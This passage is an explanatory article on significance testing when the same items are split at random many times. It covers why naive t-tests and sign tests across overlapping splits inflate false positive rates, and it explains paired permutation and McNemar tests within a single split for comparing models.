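# Significance Testing with Repeated Random Splits of the Same Items

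## What repeated random splits are for and what they estimate

A random split divides one pool of labelled items into two parts by chance. An *item* is the unit the evaluator draws independently from the population of interest, such as an exam question, a patient or a document. The evaluator uses one part, the *calibration set*, to fit or choose something about a system, and scores the system on the other part, the *evaluation set*. Repeated random splitting, also called Monte Carlo cross-validation, means dividing the same pool anew many times and reporting a summary of the scores. The related method of k-fold cross-validation cuts the pool into k equal parts and uses each part once as the evaluation set.

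Items are split into two parts because a system looks better than it is on the items used to develop it. A model can memorise its training examples, and a threshold chosen because it scored best on 100 items did so partly because of quirks in those 100. Scoring the system on other items removes that advantage, but it leaves fewer items for both development and scoring, and the result depends on which items land in which part. The two parts are also not separate studies. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls the label "independent" a misnomer for them, since both come from the same source.

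The most familiar use is training a model. In *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage*, Hamou, Kernbach and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 564 patients would need a second operation after a bleed on the surface of the brain. They trained on 75% of the patients and tested on the rest. The main split gave an AUC of 0.688. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a patient who relapsed above one who did not, and 0.5 is guessing. When they repeated the split and the training 20 times, the AUC ranged from 0.640 to 0.804, with a mean of 0.707. A team that had run only the highest-scoring split would have reported a noticeably better model. The problem remains with large evaluation sets. In *A data-centric investigation on the challenges of machine learning methods*, a study of industrial process data, 20 random splits, each with 2,000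 evaluation items, led to different tuned settings, and the best score was 25.82% better than the worst.

Setting a decision threshold needs less data than training, but the choice is still unstable. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, stop a language model's reasoning once agreement among eight sampled continuations reaches a threshold. They chose that threshold again on each of 100 random half-and-half splits of 198 hard science questions. The most common choice was selected in 37 to 75 of the splits, depending on the model. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, split 2,000 items in half 1,000 times. Each time, they used one half to choose the confidence above which software should accept a model's answer and reported results on the other half.

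Repeated splits are also used in choosing among prompts, the written instructions that a language model receives. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts on five random subsets of 50, 100 or 200 questions. Across three models and two benchmarks, the five subsets produced between two and five different winners. One model's rankings on 200 mathematics questions agreed very well overall (an average rank correlation of 0.906), but three different prompts still came first. Bad prompts were easy to identify, but the order among the good ones was mostly luck.

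A single random split may be lucky, so it is natural to repeat the split and average the results. How much this helps depends on the kind of luck involved and on what the evaluator wants to know.

### The running example

In this example, two fixed systems, A and B, answer the same pool of N = 200 items, and neither is retrained or adjusted. Only A is right on 24 items, only B is right on 14, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 162. The *paired difference* on an item is A's score minus B's score, so it is +1, −1 or 0. The 200 differences add up to 24 − 14 = 10, so A leads by 10/200 = 0.05, or five percentage points.

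An evaluator now makes R = 20 random splits into 100 calibration items and 100 evaluation items, and records A's lead on each evaluation set. The table shows the layout for a few items, using made-up assignments. Each cell gives the item's paired difference if the item is in that split's evaluation set, or a dash if it is in the calibration set.

| Item | Result | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | … | Split 20 | Splits in which it counts |
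|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only A right | +1 | – | +1 | … | +1 | 11 |
| 2 | only B right | – | −1 | −1 | … | – | 9 |
| 3 | both right | 0 | 0 | – | … | – | 10 |
| 4 | both wrong | – | – | 0 | … | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | only A right | +1 | – | – | … | +1 | 8 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 200 | both right | – | 0 | – | … | 0 | 10 |

Each split's score is the average of the paired differences in its column. If a split puts 14 of A's wins and 6 of B's into the evaluation set, the score is 0.08. If the other half had been the evaluation set, the score would have been 0.02. The 20 splits yield 20 × 100 = 2,000 paired differences, but these are copies of the same 200. Each item appears in ten evaluation sets on average, with the same value every time.

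To judge whether A's lead is real or whether 200 other items could have reversed it, evaluators usually compute a *p-value*, the probability of a lead at least this large if the two systems were equally good. By convention, they call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the systems are equal. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to this and similar mistakes.

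The *false positive rate* is the share of comparisons between equally good systems in which a test finds a significant difference. At the 0.05 level, this rate should be at most 5%, but it is much higher when the test counts every split as new evidence.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the true lead, calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true lead for 95% of fresh pools. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, but many still overstate how certain they can be that a particular interval contains the true value.

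Researchers often compute these quantities with a permutation test or the bootstrap. A *permutation test* produces a p-value by randomly swapping the labels "A" and "B" on individual items. If A and B are equally good, the labels on any one item are interchangeable, so the swaps show how large a lead chance alone can create. The *bootstrap* measures uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data and seeing how much the result varies. With repeated splits, one could resample either the 200 items or the 20 split scores, but the two choices measure different kinds of uncertainty.

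### Where the variation comes from

If the evaluator had collected a different 200 items, A might have had 19 wins instead of 24, and B might have had 20 instead of 14. This variation comes from the *pool*, and no handling of the existing items can remove it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if both models give the same answers on every rerun, the second is not reliably better, because a score near 50 moves by about 5 from one draw of 100 questions to the next.

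The evaluator's random division of the pool also adds variation. In the running example, with the pool held fixed, the scores of different splits scatter around 0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.031. Averaging over splits reduces this variation, so the mean of 20 splits has a standard deviation of only about 0.007. The variation due to the pool itself, estimated from the same 200 paired differences, is also about 0.031, but it stays the same however many splits are averaged. The two figures match because each split divides the pool in half.

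Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, write the general rule, which goes back to Nadeau and Bengio, in one line. If σ² is the variance of a single split score and τ the covariance between the scores of two splits, then

Variance of the mean of R splits = σ²/R + ((R − 1)/R) × τ.

As R grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches τ, a floor set by the finite pool of items. More splits are worthwhile while the first term is large. Adding items is the only change that lowers the floor by itself.

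In the threshold example, Wang and Zhu found that accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points across their 100 splits of 198 questions. By the same arithmetic, a system with one fixed threshold and 80% accuracy would show about 2.8 points just from halving 198 questions at random. So the unstable threshold probably added little to the spread in accuracy, which fits their conclusion that accuracy does not depend on the exact threshold.

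The last source is *randomness inside the system*. A neural network starts training from random values, and a language model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Whether repeated splits average this out depends on what the evaluator reruns. Retraining from new random values in every split averages out the effect of the starting values. But many evaluators of language models generate one answer per item, store it, and then randomly split the stored results 20 times. If A got item 1 right by luck, that same lucky answer counts in all 11 evaluation sets that contain item 1. The evaluator can fix this by generating several answers per item.

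Choices that carry over from split to split cause the same problem in training. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared repetition that saves compute with an ideal procedure that redoes everything each time, including the search for good training settings. Redrawing only the random start, up to 100 times, was equivalent to about two runs of the ideal procedure on the task where it worked best. Eve and colleagues note that retraining on one fixed split averages out the errors peculiar to each fit, but not the errors that any fit would make on those evaluation items.

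Studies differ on which source of variation matters most. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source at a time on five tasks, with 200 runs each, and found that resampling the data moved scores the most. The variance from random initialization was generally less than half as large. Wang finds that when language models are compared on the same questions, randomness in the answers typically outweighs variation from the questions. I see no conflict, because pairing cancels the difficulty that both models share and so reduces the variation from the questions. Still, generation noise can't be assumed to be small.

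### Three targets

Repeated random splits are used to answer at least three different questions, which evaluators tend to confuse.

In the running example, the target is the performance of *two fixed systems on new items*. The uncertainty has to include the sampling of the pool, plus the randomness of generation if users will receive freshly generated answers. It should not include the split, because neither system depends on the calibration set. The evaluator could score both systems on all 200 items, and the lead averaged over every possible split is exactly the full-pool lead of 0.05. Splitting fixed systems loses some precision and gains nothing, but people still do it, often because other systems in the same comparison need calibrating.

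A team that will choose a prompt or a threshold and then deploy it wants to know the performance of a *calibrate-then-deploy procedure*. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the expected score on a new item of whatever the procedure returns, averaged over the calibration sample, the procedure's own randomness and the new item. The winning prompt's score on the items used to choose it usually overstates this performance. The uncertainty must cover the choice as well as the scoring, because an item can be scored in some splits and influence the choice in others. The paper's proposed method accounts for both effects. Its guarantee is narrower than the definition, because it takes a finished search and a fixed shortlist of candidates as given, so it does not cover what a new search might have found.

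Researchers who compare methods usually care about *a learning algorithm over fresh training sets*, meaning the average quality of the models it produces from training sets of a given size. The uncertainty must then include the training items, the random start and the evaluation items. Eve and colleagues count any internal tuning as part of the algorithm, so calibrate-then-deploy is formally a case of this. In practice, less depends on the calibration set than on a training set, because changing a prompt leaves the underlying model alone, while retraining replaces it.

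Each split trains models on fewer items than the full pool contains, so the resulting estimate describes slightly weaker models than the full pool would produce. In a simulation in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023), training on 80 of 90 items gave an average estimated error of 0.859, compared with 0.851 for models trained on all 90. This gap is negligible compared with the scatter of the estimate, but it can be larger when models train on only half the pool.

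### The one model that goes into use

A hospital about to deploy a model trained on all its data wants to know that model's accuracy, and none of these targets is quite that. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel (2012) argue in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation* that repeating cross-validation does not provide this accuracy.

They distinguish four quantities. α1 is the average accuracy of models trained on fresh samples of the same size as the actual sample. α2 is the accuracy of the one model trained on the actual sample. α3 is like α1, but for the smaller training sets that cross-validation uses. µk is the average cross-validation result over all possible ways of splitting the actual sample into k parts. Repeated cross-validation estimates µk, and enough repetitions can make the estimate as precise as desired. But µk depends on the particular sample and is not guaranteed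 to be close to any of the α's.

To test this, they treated nine large datasets as whole populations, so that they could determine α2, and trained two kinds of classifier on a sample of 200 from each. The 95% confidence interval from a single tenfold cross-validation contained α2 in 14 of 18 cases. With ten repetitions the count fell to 5, and with thirty it fell to 2. With samples of 1,000, the corresponding counts were 15, 6 and 5. For one decision tree, the interval from a single cross-validation was 65.8% to 78.2%, which contained the true value of 76.1%. After thirty repetitions the interval had narrowed to 71.0% to 73.3% and no longer contained it.

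Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove a special case in *Cross-validation*. In ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's error, given the input features, so it can't show whether this particular fit is better or worse than usual. The same holds for data splitting. Both methods estimate the average error over training sets, so they suit a researcher comparing algorithms better than a hospital assessing one fitted model.

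The argument also applies to Bouthillier and colleagues' recommendation to use multiple splits. They give a standard error that shrinks to zero as the number of splits grows. This standard error is correct for their target, an average over splits of one finite dataset, which is the same quantity as µk. It is too small for anyone who wants to generalise to new data.

Still, the experiment combines two problems. The intervals have the wrong target because the models inside cross-validation learn from less data, and most of the missed values did lie above the interval. The intervals are also too narrow. Their published widths match the formula for independent trials applied to every prediction, which counts 200 items tested thirty times as 6,000 items. Fixed systems like A and B avoid the first problem, because they are not refitted and their scores across splits average to their score on the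 whole pool, but their intervals would still be just as overly narrow.

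## Why a test across splits counts the same items many times

Student's *t-test* is the usual way to test whether the average of several numbers differs from zero. It divides the average by its *standard error*, an estimate of how much the average would vary if someone repeated the study. For R independent numbers with standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√R. A ratio above roughly 2 or below roughly −2 has a p-value below 0.05.

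An evaluator with 20 split scores can run this test. If the scores in the running example average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.0307, the standard error is 0.0307/√20 = 0.0069, t is about 7.3, and the p-value is below one in a million. Yet only 24 items favor A and 14 count against it, and 38 tosses of a fair coin give a result at least that lopsided about one time in seven. A *split-level test*, which uses the split scores as its observations, makes this weak evidence look nearly certain even though no items have been added.

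### How much two evaluation sets have in common

Suppose each split puts n of the N items into the evaluation set. An item in one evaluation set has probability n/N of being in another, so two evaluation sets share n × n/N = n²/N items on average. If each evaluation set has 100 of 200 items, two sets share 50 on average. The number varies from pair to pair, usually between 43 and 57.

The shared items make the split scores rise and fall together. Let v be the variance of the paired difference on a single item. For fixed systems, a split score is the average of n independent paired differences, so its variance over fresh pools is σ² = v/n. Different items are independent, which means that only the shared ones contribute to the covariance of two split scores. Each shared item enters both averages with weight 1/n and contributes v/n². Multiplying by the n²/N shared items gives a covariance of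 v/N. The *split correlation* ρ is this covariance divided by the variance:

ρ = (v/N) / (v/n) = n/N.

The derivation comes from *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 1999). It requires that an item's result does not depend on the calibration set, which is true of fixed systems. The variance v cancels, so the correlation is the same for right-or-wrong marks, ratings out of ten or any other score averaged over items. The correlation is 0.5 when each split uses half the pool for evaluation and 0.2 when it uses a fifth.

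Writing the covariance τ as σ²ρ turns the general rule for repeated splits into

Variance of the mean of R splits = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/R).

Its floor, σ²ρ, equals v/N, the variance of the lead on the full pool. In the example, σ is 0.043. The mean of 20 half-splits has a variance of 0.525σ², so its standard error is 0.0315. A's lead of 0.05 amounts to 1.59 of these standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.11. (Counting coin tosses gives 0.14, because wins come in whole numbers and the normal curve ignores this.)

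Twenty independent evaluation sets of 100 items would require 2,000 items and reduce the variance to σ²/20. The 20 overlapping sets reduce it only as much as 1/0.525 = 1.9 independent sets would. No number of half-splits can reduce it more than two independent sets would, because two evaluation sets with no items in common already use the whole pool.

### What the spread across splits measures

The t-test goes wrong because it estimates the standard deviation from the split scores. If the pool contains too many items that suit A, most split scores are too high, and so is their average. Subtracting the average from each score removes this shared excess and leaves only the scatter caused by the random division. Nadeau and Bengio show that the variance of this scatter is on average σ²(1 − ρ), not σ².

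Each split's score is a draw from the scores of all possible splits of this one pool of items. More splits give a more precise picture of those scores, but no information about the scores that other pools would have produced.

The naive standard error is therefore wrong twice over. The spread of 0.031 understates the true standard deviation of a split score, which is 0.043. The test then divides by √20, or about 4.5, although averaging 20 overlapping half-splits reduces the standard deviation by a factor of only 1.4. Together, these mistakes make the standard error 4.6 times too small. In general, the true variance of the mean exceeds the naive estimate by a factor of

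1 + Rρ/(1 − ρ),

which is 21 in the example. Nadeau and Bengio call this the "political ratio", because statisticians call a test liberal if it rejects too readily.

The t of 7.3 shows only that A's lead on these particular 200 items is not zero, which was already clear from the difference between 24 and 14. Using more splits strengthens the evidence for that same fact.

### How often equally good systems look different

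If A and B are equally good, a sound t statistic has a standard deviation of about 1. The naive one has a standard deviation of √(1 + Rρ/(1 − ρ)). The false positive rate is therefore approximately

P(|Z| > c/√(1 + Rρ/(1 − ρ))),

where Z is a standard normal variable and c is the critical value of the t-test. For 20 splits, c is 2.09. With half-splits the square root is 4.58, so a result only has to land 0.46 of its actual standard deviations from zero to count as significant. That happens 65% of the time.

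The table shows the effect of changing the number of splits. The middle columns are for the running example, with A's average lead held at 0.05. The last two columns give the formula's results for fixed systems that are equally good.

| Splits (R) | Naive t | Correct z | Correct p | False positives, half the items evaluated | False positives, a fifth evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.3 | 1.59 | 0.11 | 65% | 39% |
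| 50 | 11.5 | 1.61 | 0.11 | 78% | 58% |
| 100 | 16.3 | 1.62 | 0.11 | 84% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 51.5 | 1.63 | 0.10 | 95% | 90% |

The false positive rate does not depend on the number of items. With 20 half-splits, the test finds a significant difference between equally good systems as often with 200,000 items as with 200, because a larger pool shrinks the lead that one system gets by chance and the naive standard error in the same proportion.

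As R grows, the rate approaches 100% except in pools where the two systems tie exactly, because the test then has no lead to magnify. Such ties occur in about 6% of pools when the systems are equally good and differ on about 38 of 200 items.

The warning against this test goes back to Dietterich (1998), *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, which concluded that it "should never be employed". The t-test across random splits was then the most popular test in the machine learning literature. Dietterich simulated two algorithms with the same overall error rate but opposite weaknesses. Algorithm A made few errors on one half of the population and many on the other, and algorithm B did the reverse. Any sample contained slightly too many items from one half, which gave one algorithm a chance advantage. The t-test magnified that advantage until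 it became significant, and did so more often as the number of splits grew.

In the experiment that made this problem famous, Dietterich varied the number of splits in one setting, and the false positive rate stayed below 25% even with 100 splits. For fixed systems and splits of the same proportions, two thirds and one third, the formula gives 78%. The simulated rate was lower because the simulation redrew at random, in every split, whether each algorithm got an item right, so only the tendency to get it right carried over. With stored answers, chance successes and errors carry over too.

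### Sign tests and rank tests

Split scores may not follow a bell curve, so evaluators sometimes choose a test that does not assume one. The *sign test* counts only the splits in which A leads. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also ranks the splits by the size of the lead, so that large leads count more. Both tests still require independent observations, which repeated splits of the same items do not provide.

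In the running example, A leads in about 19 of 20 half-splits. For 20 independent comparisons, a count of 19 to 1 would give a p-value of 0.00004. But the splits agree mainly because they are all drawn from the same 24 wins and 14 losses.

With 20 half-splits, the sign test has a false positive rate of about 57%, hardly better than the t-test's 65%. When systems A and B are equally good, A's lead over B varies around zero from one fresh pool of items to the next. The leads on half-splits of a single pool vary around that pool's lead with the same standard deviation. The share of splits in which A leads is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so if we ignore ties, every count from 0 to 20 is equally likely. The sign test gives a significant result when A leads in at most 5 or at least 15 splits, which covers 12 of the 21 possible counts.

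*Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments* (Bouckaert, 2004) measured the problem with retrained models. It compared two standard classifiers on 1,000 synthetic datasets of 300 items each, built so that neither classifier could outperform the other. At a nominal 5% significance level, a Wilcoxon rank test had a false positive rate of 14.8% on random splits and 55.2% on all 100 scores from ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation.

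Averaging the ten folds of each repetition first, which leaves ten numbers to test, raised the rate to 59.8%. Having fewer observations did not help, because each average covered all 300 items and the ten averages were nearly identical. Bouckaert reports similar results for the sign test and the t-test.

### When each split refits the systems

If each split is used to train a model or to choose a threshold or a prompt, the splits depend on each other in a second way, because an item used for evaluation in one split helps calibrate the systems in another. Eve and colleagues call this train/test coupling.

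Two scores can move together even when their evaluation sets have no item in common. Dietterich illustrates this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each item the label of the most similar training item. Suppose the pool contains a large cluster of one class and a small cluster of another. The evaluator cuts the pool in half, trains on one half and evaluates on the other, and then swaps them. If the whole small cluster falls in one half, both scores are lower. When the cluster is in the evaluation set, the training set has no items of its class, so the classifier gets every item in the cluster wrong. When the cluster is in the training set, it can cause errors on nearby items of the other class. If the cluster divides evenly between the halves, both scores are good.

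Refitting can also weaken the correlation. Each fit has its own quirks, which add to the variance of that split's score but not to its covariance with the other scores. The formula ρ = n/N leaves out both effects, so it is only approximate here. Nadeau and Bengio call it "very naive". They expected it to work best for stable methods, such as simple parametric models, and worse for decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, whose predictions can change a lot with the training set.

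Nadeau and Bengio then measured the correlation in simulations. For half-splits, where the formula gives 0.5, the differences between two algorithms retrained on each split had a correlation of about 0.12 to 0.48. For a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier trained to recognise letters, the correlation was between 0.13 and 0.21. Even correlations this low imply false positive rates of 30% to 40% with 20 half-splits. In a shorter version of the paper, they call the uncorrected test's false positive rate on this task "ridiculously high".

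Eve and colleagues also found that the formula can overstate the dependence. If each split evaluates on a fifth of the items, the formula predicts that 20 splits reduce the noise about as much as a test set four times as large would. On real data, they measured reductions equivalent to a test set up to about eleven times as large. The formula should be more accurate for calibrating a threshold or a prompt than for training, as long as most items keep the same result regardless of the calibration set.

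The split scores alone do not determine ρ. They provide an average and a spread, but there are three unknowns: the true lead, the variance of a split score and the correlation. A spread of 0.031 could come from independent scores with that standard deviation, or from strongly correlated scores with a much larger one. Nadeau and Bengio prove that, in general, the split scores cannot give an unbiased, non-negative estimate of the variance of their mean.

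Remedies such as the corrected resampled t-test therefore assume a value for the correlation ρ, and that value can determine whether a difference counts as significant. In a worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a naive t-test on 50 differences from tenfold cross-validation gives a t of 4.42 and a p-value of 0.000055. Assuming a ρ of 0.1 lowers t to 1.73 and raises the p-value to 0.091.

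### Measured false positive rates for retrained models

The largest set of simulations is in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, from May 2026. Zeng, Li and colleagues used four datasets: handwritten digits, brain images, forest types and metabolic pathways. They drew a random sample from each dataset and made two copies of it. They shuffled the labels of the same percentage of items in both copies, but chose those items separately for each copy. They then ran the same algorithm with the same cross-validation splits on both copies.

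The two resulting models differed, but neither had an expected advantage, so every significant difference was a false positive. The team varied the dataset, the sample size, the share of shuffled labels and the tuning method, which gave 420 scenarios. They repeated the procedure 100 times for most scenarios.

With a single run of tenfold cross-validation, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test both had an average false positive rate of about 19%. With 30 repetitions, the average was 77%, and the rate exceeded 5% in all 420 scenarios. The average kept rising towards 100% with more repetitions.

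These two figures help separate the two kinds of dependence. A single run of tenfold cross-validation evaluates each item once, so its evaluation sets do not overlap, and a t-test across the ten folds would be roughly correct for fixed systems. The excess over 5% in a single run must therefore come from dependence in training. The increase from 19% to 77% appears when the evaluator scores the same items repeatedly.

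Solving the formula for the correlation gives about 0.13 for both rates. This figure is rough because it treats 420 different scenarios as one, but it is higher than the 0.1 that n/N gives for tenfold cross-validation. So n/N can also be too low. An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because a correction based on it still produces too many false positives.

Zeng and colleagues also ran the t-test on individual items instead of fold averages. On the metabolic data, this raised the false positive rate of a single run from 24% to 38%. Each item counted only once, but the test didn't account for the fact that all the items in a fold shared the same trained model. Counting each item once is enough to compare two fixed systems, but a claim about learning algorithms also has to account for chance variation in the training set.

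In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues created two evenly matched classifiers in a different way. They trained a logistic regression, a model that weights each input and adds up the results. They then made one version by adding a random vector to the weights and another by subtracting the same vector, so the design favours neither version.

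They compared such pairs on three tasks: distinguishing patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, distinguishing people with autism from people without it, and identifying the sex of children from brain scans. They used between 2 and 50 folds and up to ten repetitions, and ran each combination 100 times. In the children's data, going from one repetition to ten raised the share of significant t-tests by 49 percentage points on average. Going from 2 folds to 50 raised it by 7 points.

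Jafrasteh and colleagues attribute any difference between the two versions to chance. This is true on average over random vectors, but a particular vector can make one version truly more accurate on new people, so the share of significant results is not strictly a false positive rate. The increase is still a serious problem for the test, because the extra repetitions added no children to the study but changed the conclusion in about half of the comparisons.

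The pattern was much the same for small neural networks, and it largely persisted when the team replaced the t-test with a permutation test on the accuracy scores. A permutation test is no safer than a t-test if it permutes the scores of overlapping splits. The effect of the repetitions was weaker with 100,000 synthetic items than with 10,000.

### How common the mistake is

Zeng and colleagues also searched biomedical studies published between June 2020 and June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15, and found 1,875 that compared predictive performance using cross-validation. More than half of these (1,008) did not clearly report any test or confidence interval for the comparison. After further exclusions, mostly of studies that described their procedure unclearly or did not test fold-level results, 210 remained. Of those, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds.

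The share did not change detectably over the five years. It had no detectable relation to the journal's impact factor or statistical policies, or to whether the researchers shared their data and code. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge making the same mistake in some of their earlier papers.

The 97% applies only to studies that tested fold-level results and described the test clearly, not to all 1,875. It does not mean that 97% of the findings are false. Where a study ran cross-validation only once, the simulations suggest a false positive rate closer to 19% than 77%, and many of the differences may be real, but readers cannot tell which ones from the published p-values.

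The Python library *MLxtend* still includes the test, although *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) advises against using it in practice and explains that the library includes it for comparison studies. The library's documentation page, *Resampled paired t test*, lists defaults of 30 splits with 30% of the items in each evaluation set. With these defaults, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 58% for equally good systems whose results do not depend on the training set.

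## The paired permutation test within one split

Within a single split, each evaluation item counts only once, so overlap between evaluation sets is not a problem. The evaluator can run an *item-level test*, which treats each item as one observation, on that evaluation set alone. The *paired permutation test* is the most flexible option because it works for accuracy, graded scores and metrics such as F1 without a formula for the standard error.

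### The procedure

1. Finish calibration, using only the calibration set to fit or choose anything about the systems.
2. Freeze both systems, run them on every evaluation item, and record both results for each item.
3. Compute the difference between the two systems on the chosen metric.
4. Toss a fair coin for each item. On heads, swap A's result with B's, leaving the correct answer where it is. Then recompute the difference.
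5. Repeat step 4 many times, for example 9,999, and count the *exceedances*: the repetitions in which the difference, ignoring its sign, is at least as large as the original one.
6. Report p = (1 + exceedances)/(repetitions + 1).

The added 1 counts the original arrangement, which the coin tosses can also produce. Without it, the p-value can be 0. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, under the null hypothesis, it falls at or below any number c with probability at most c, so a valid p-value is practically never 0. Hemerik and Goeman (2017), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that adding the 1 keeps the false positive rate within its limit even with few repetitions. Leaving it out does appreciable harm with 25 to 100 repetitions, and much more when an evaluator lowers the threshold to allow for many comparisons.

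Extra repetitions mainly make the p-value reproducible. If the full set of swaps gives a p-value of 0.019, two evaluators who each run 999 repetitions could easily report 0.013 and 0.026.

Step 2 matters more than it seems because published results often include only averages. For that reason, Chandrahas (2026) had to use an unpaired test on nine well-known models in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) estimates that, across 40 comparisons of open models, the standard unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test with the same power.

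### The null hypothesis

The test's null hypothesis is that the results of A and B on a randomly drawn item are *exchangeable*. This means that, for any values a and b, A getting a and B getting b is as probable as A getting b and B getting a.

The test is valid for any given calibration set. Once that set is fixed, both systems are fixed rules, and the evaluation items are fresh draws that had no part in making them. Under the null hypothesis, each item's two results were equally likely to go to A and B either way round, regardless of the other items. In a 100-item evaluation set, all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of assigning the results to A and B are therefore equally likely, and the original assignment has at most a 5% chance of being among the 5% with the largest differences. Since this holds for every calibration set, it also holds on average over calibration sets. *Certified Topological Interaction in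 Neural Representations* (2026) also uses a conditional null hypothesis, in which two versions of a network are exchangeable "given the shared preprocessing".

The argument fails if a team picks A's prompt after looking at scores on the evaluation set, because the two systems' scores on an item are then no longer exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Choosing the split after seeing its result causes a similar problem. Because the test treats the calibration set as fixed, its result applies only to the two systems as calibrated on that set, and doesn't show which would have won if the team had calibrated on other items.

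For right-or-wrong scores, exchangeability is equivalent to equal average performance, because both mean that "only A right" is as likely as "only B right". For graded scores, exchangeability requires the paired differences to be symmetric around zero, not just to average zero.

Suppose A scores 0.1 higher than B on 90% of items and 0.9 lower on the other 10%. Their averages are equal, but the differences are far from symmetric. An evaluation set of 20 items has a 12% chance of containing none of the items where A scores lower. All 20 differences are then +0.1, and the p-value is about 0.000002. As a test of equal averages, the permutation test therefore has a false positive rate of at least 12% with 20 items. With 100 items, the rate is about 7%.

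Swapping two results reverses the sign of their paired difference, so a permutation test that compares averages this way is also called a *sign-flip test*. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) proves that sign flips reach the correct error rate in large samples when the differences are independent and average zero, even if they are not symmetric, as long as a few observations don't dominate. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) has a similar result that covers even very skewed data. Whether the differences are symmetric therefore matters most for small evaluation sets with rare, large failures, and matters less as the number of items grows.

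*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which compares ways of giving feedback to coding models on up to 36 tasks, supplements its sign-flip tests with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, which reduces the influence of extreme differences, but like the sign-flip test it assumes symmetry, so it does not check that assumption. Plotting the differences would be more informative.

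### Right-or-wrong scores and the McNemar test

In a typical half-split of the running example, the evaluation set contains 12 of A's 24 wins and 7 of B's 14. The systems tie on the other 81 items, where swapping their results changes nothing. Only the 19 disagreements affect the result, and each behaves like a fair coin toss.

Nineteen coins can fall in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways. In 188,368 of them, one system leads by at least five items, so the two-sided p-value is 188,368/524,288 = 0.36. No random sampling is necessary. If d is the number of disagreements and w the larger number of wins, the formula is

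p = 2 × [C(d, w) + C(d, w + 1) + … + C(d, d)] / 2^d,

where C(d, w) is the number of ways to choose w items out of d. (If the wins are equal, p is 1.) This is the exact *McNemar test*, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data. The permutation test with random swaps approaches the same value as the repetitions increase.

A split that favors A more might contain 15 of A's wins and only 4 of B's. Its p-value is 10,072/524,288 = 0.019, which is significant, although the systems and the pool are the same. About 4% of half-splits give A a lead that large, so an evaluator who draws 20 half-splits has roughly an even chance of seeing at least one such lead.

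| Wins for A and B | A's lead | Two-sided p | One-sided p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–7 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 14–5 | 0.09 | 0.064 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| 15–4 | 0.11 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

The *mid-p* in the last column is a less strict version of the exact test's p-value. With 19 disagreements, no exact p-value is possible between 0.019 and 0.064, so an exact test at the 5% level has an actual false positive rate of only 1.9%. The mid-p compensates by counting only half the probability of results exactly as lopsided as the observed one.

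Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated error rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The false positive rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test and 3.5% for the mid-p test, and the mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. The usual large-sample version averaged 4.3% and often exceeded 5%, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact test at all.

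That advice is too strong for someone who wants a guarantee, which the mid-p lacks, and the exact test loses less power as the number of disagreements grows. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, the exact test detected real differences about 76% of the time, against 79% for the mid-p. The choice of test can still determine whether a close result counts as significant. One language model led another by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 from the large-sample test and 0.054 from the exact one. An evaluator should choose the test before looking at the results, and treat two p-values this close as the same evidence.

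The exact test is now common in evaluations of language models. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, applies it to every pair of six models on the same 30 cases. *Maya a1* (2026) combines it with a stricter significance level of 0.01 and a minimum lead of five percentage points. The team fixed both before computing the results it wanted to test. A minimum lead is sensible with large evaluation sets, where a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

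### Small p-values, ties and direction

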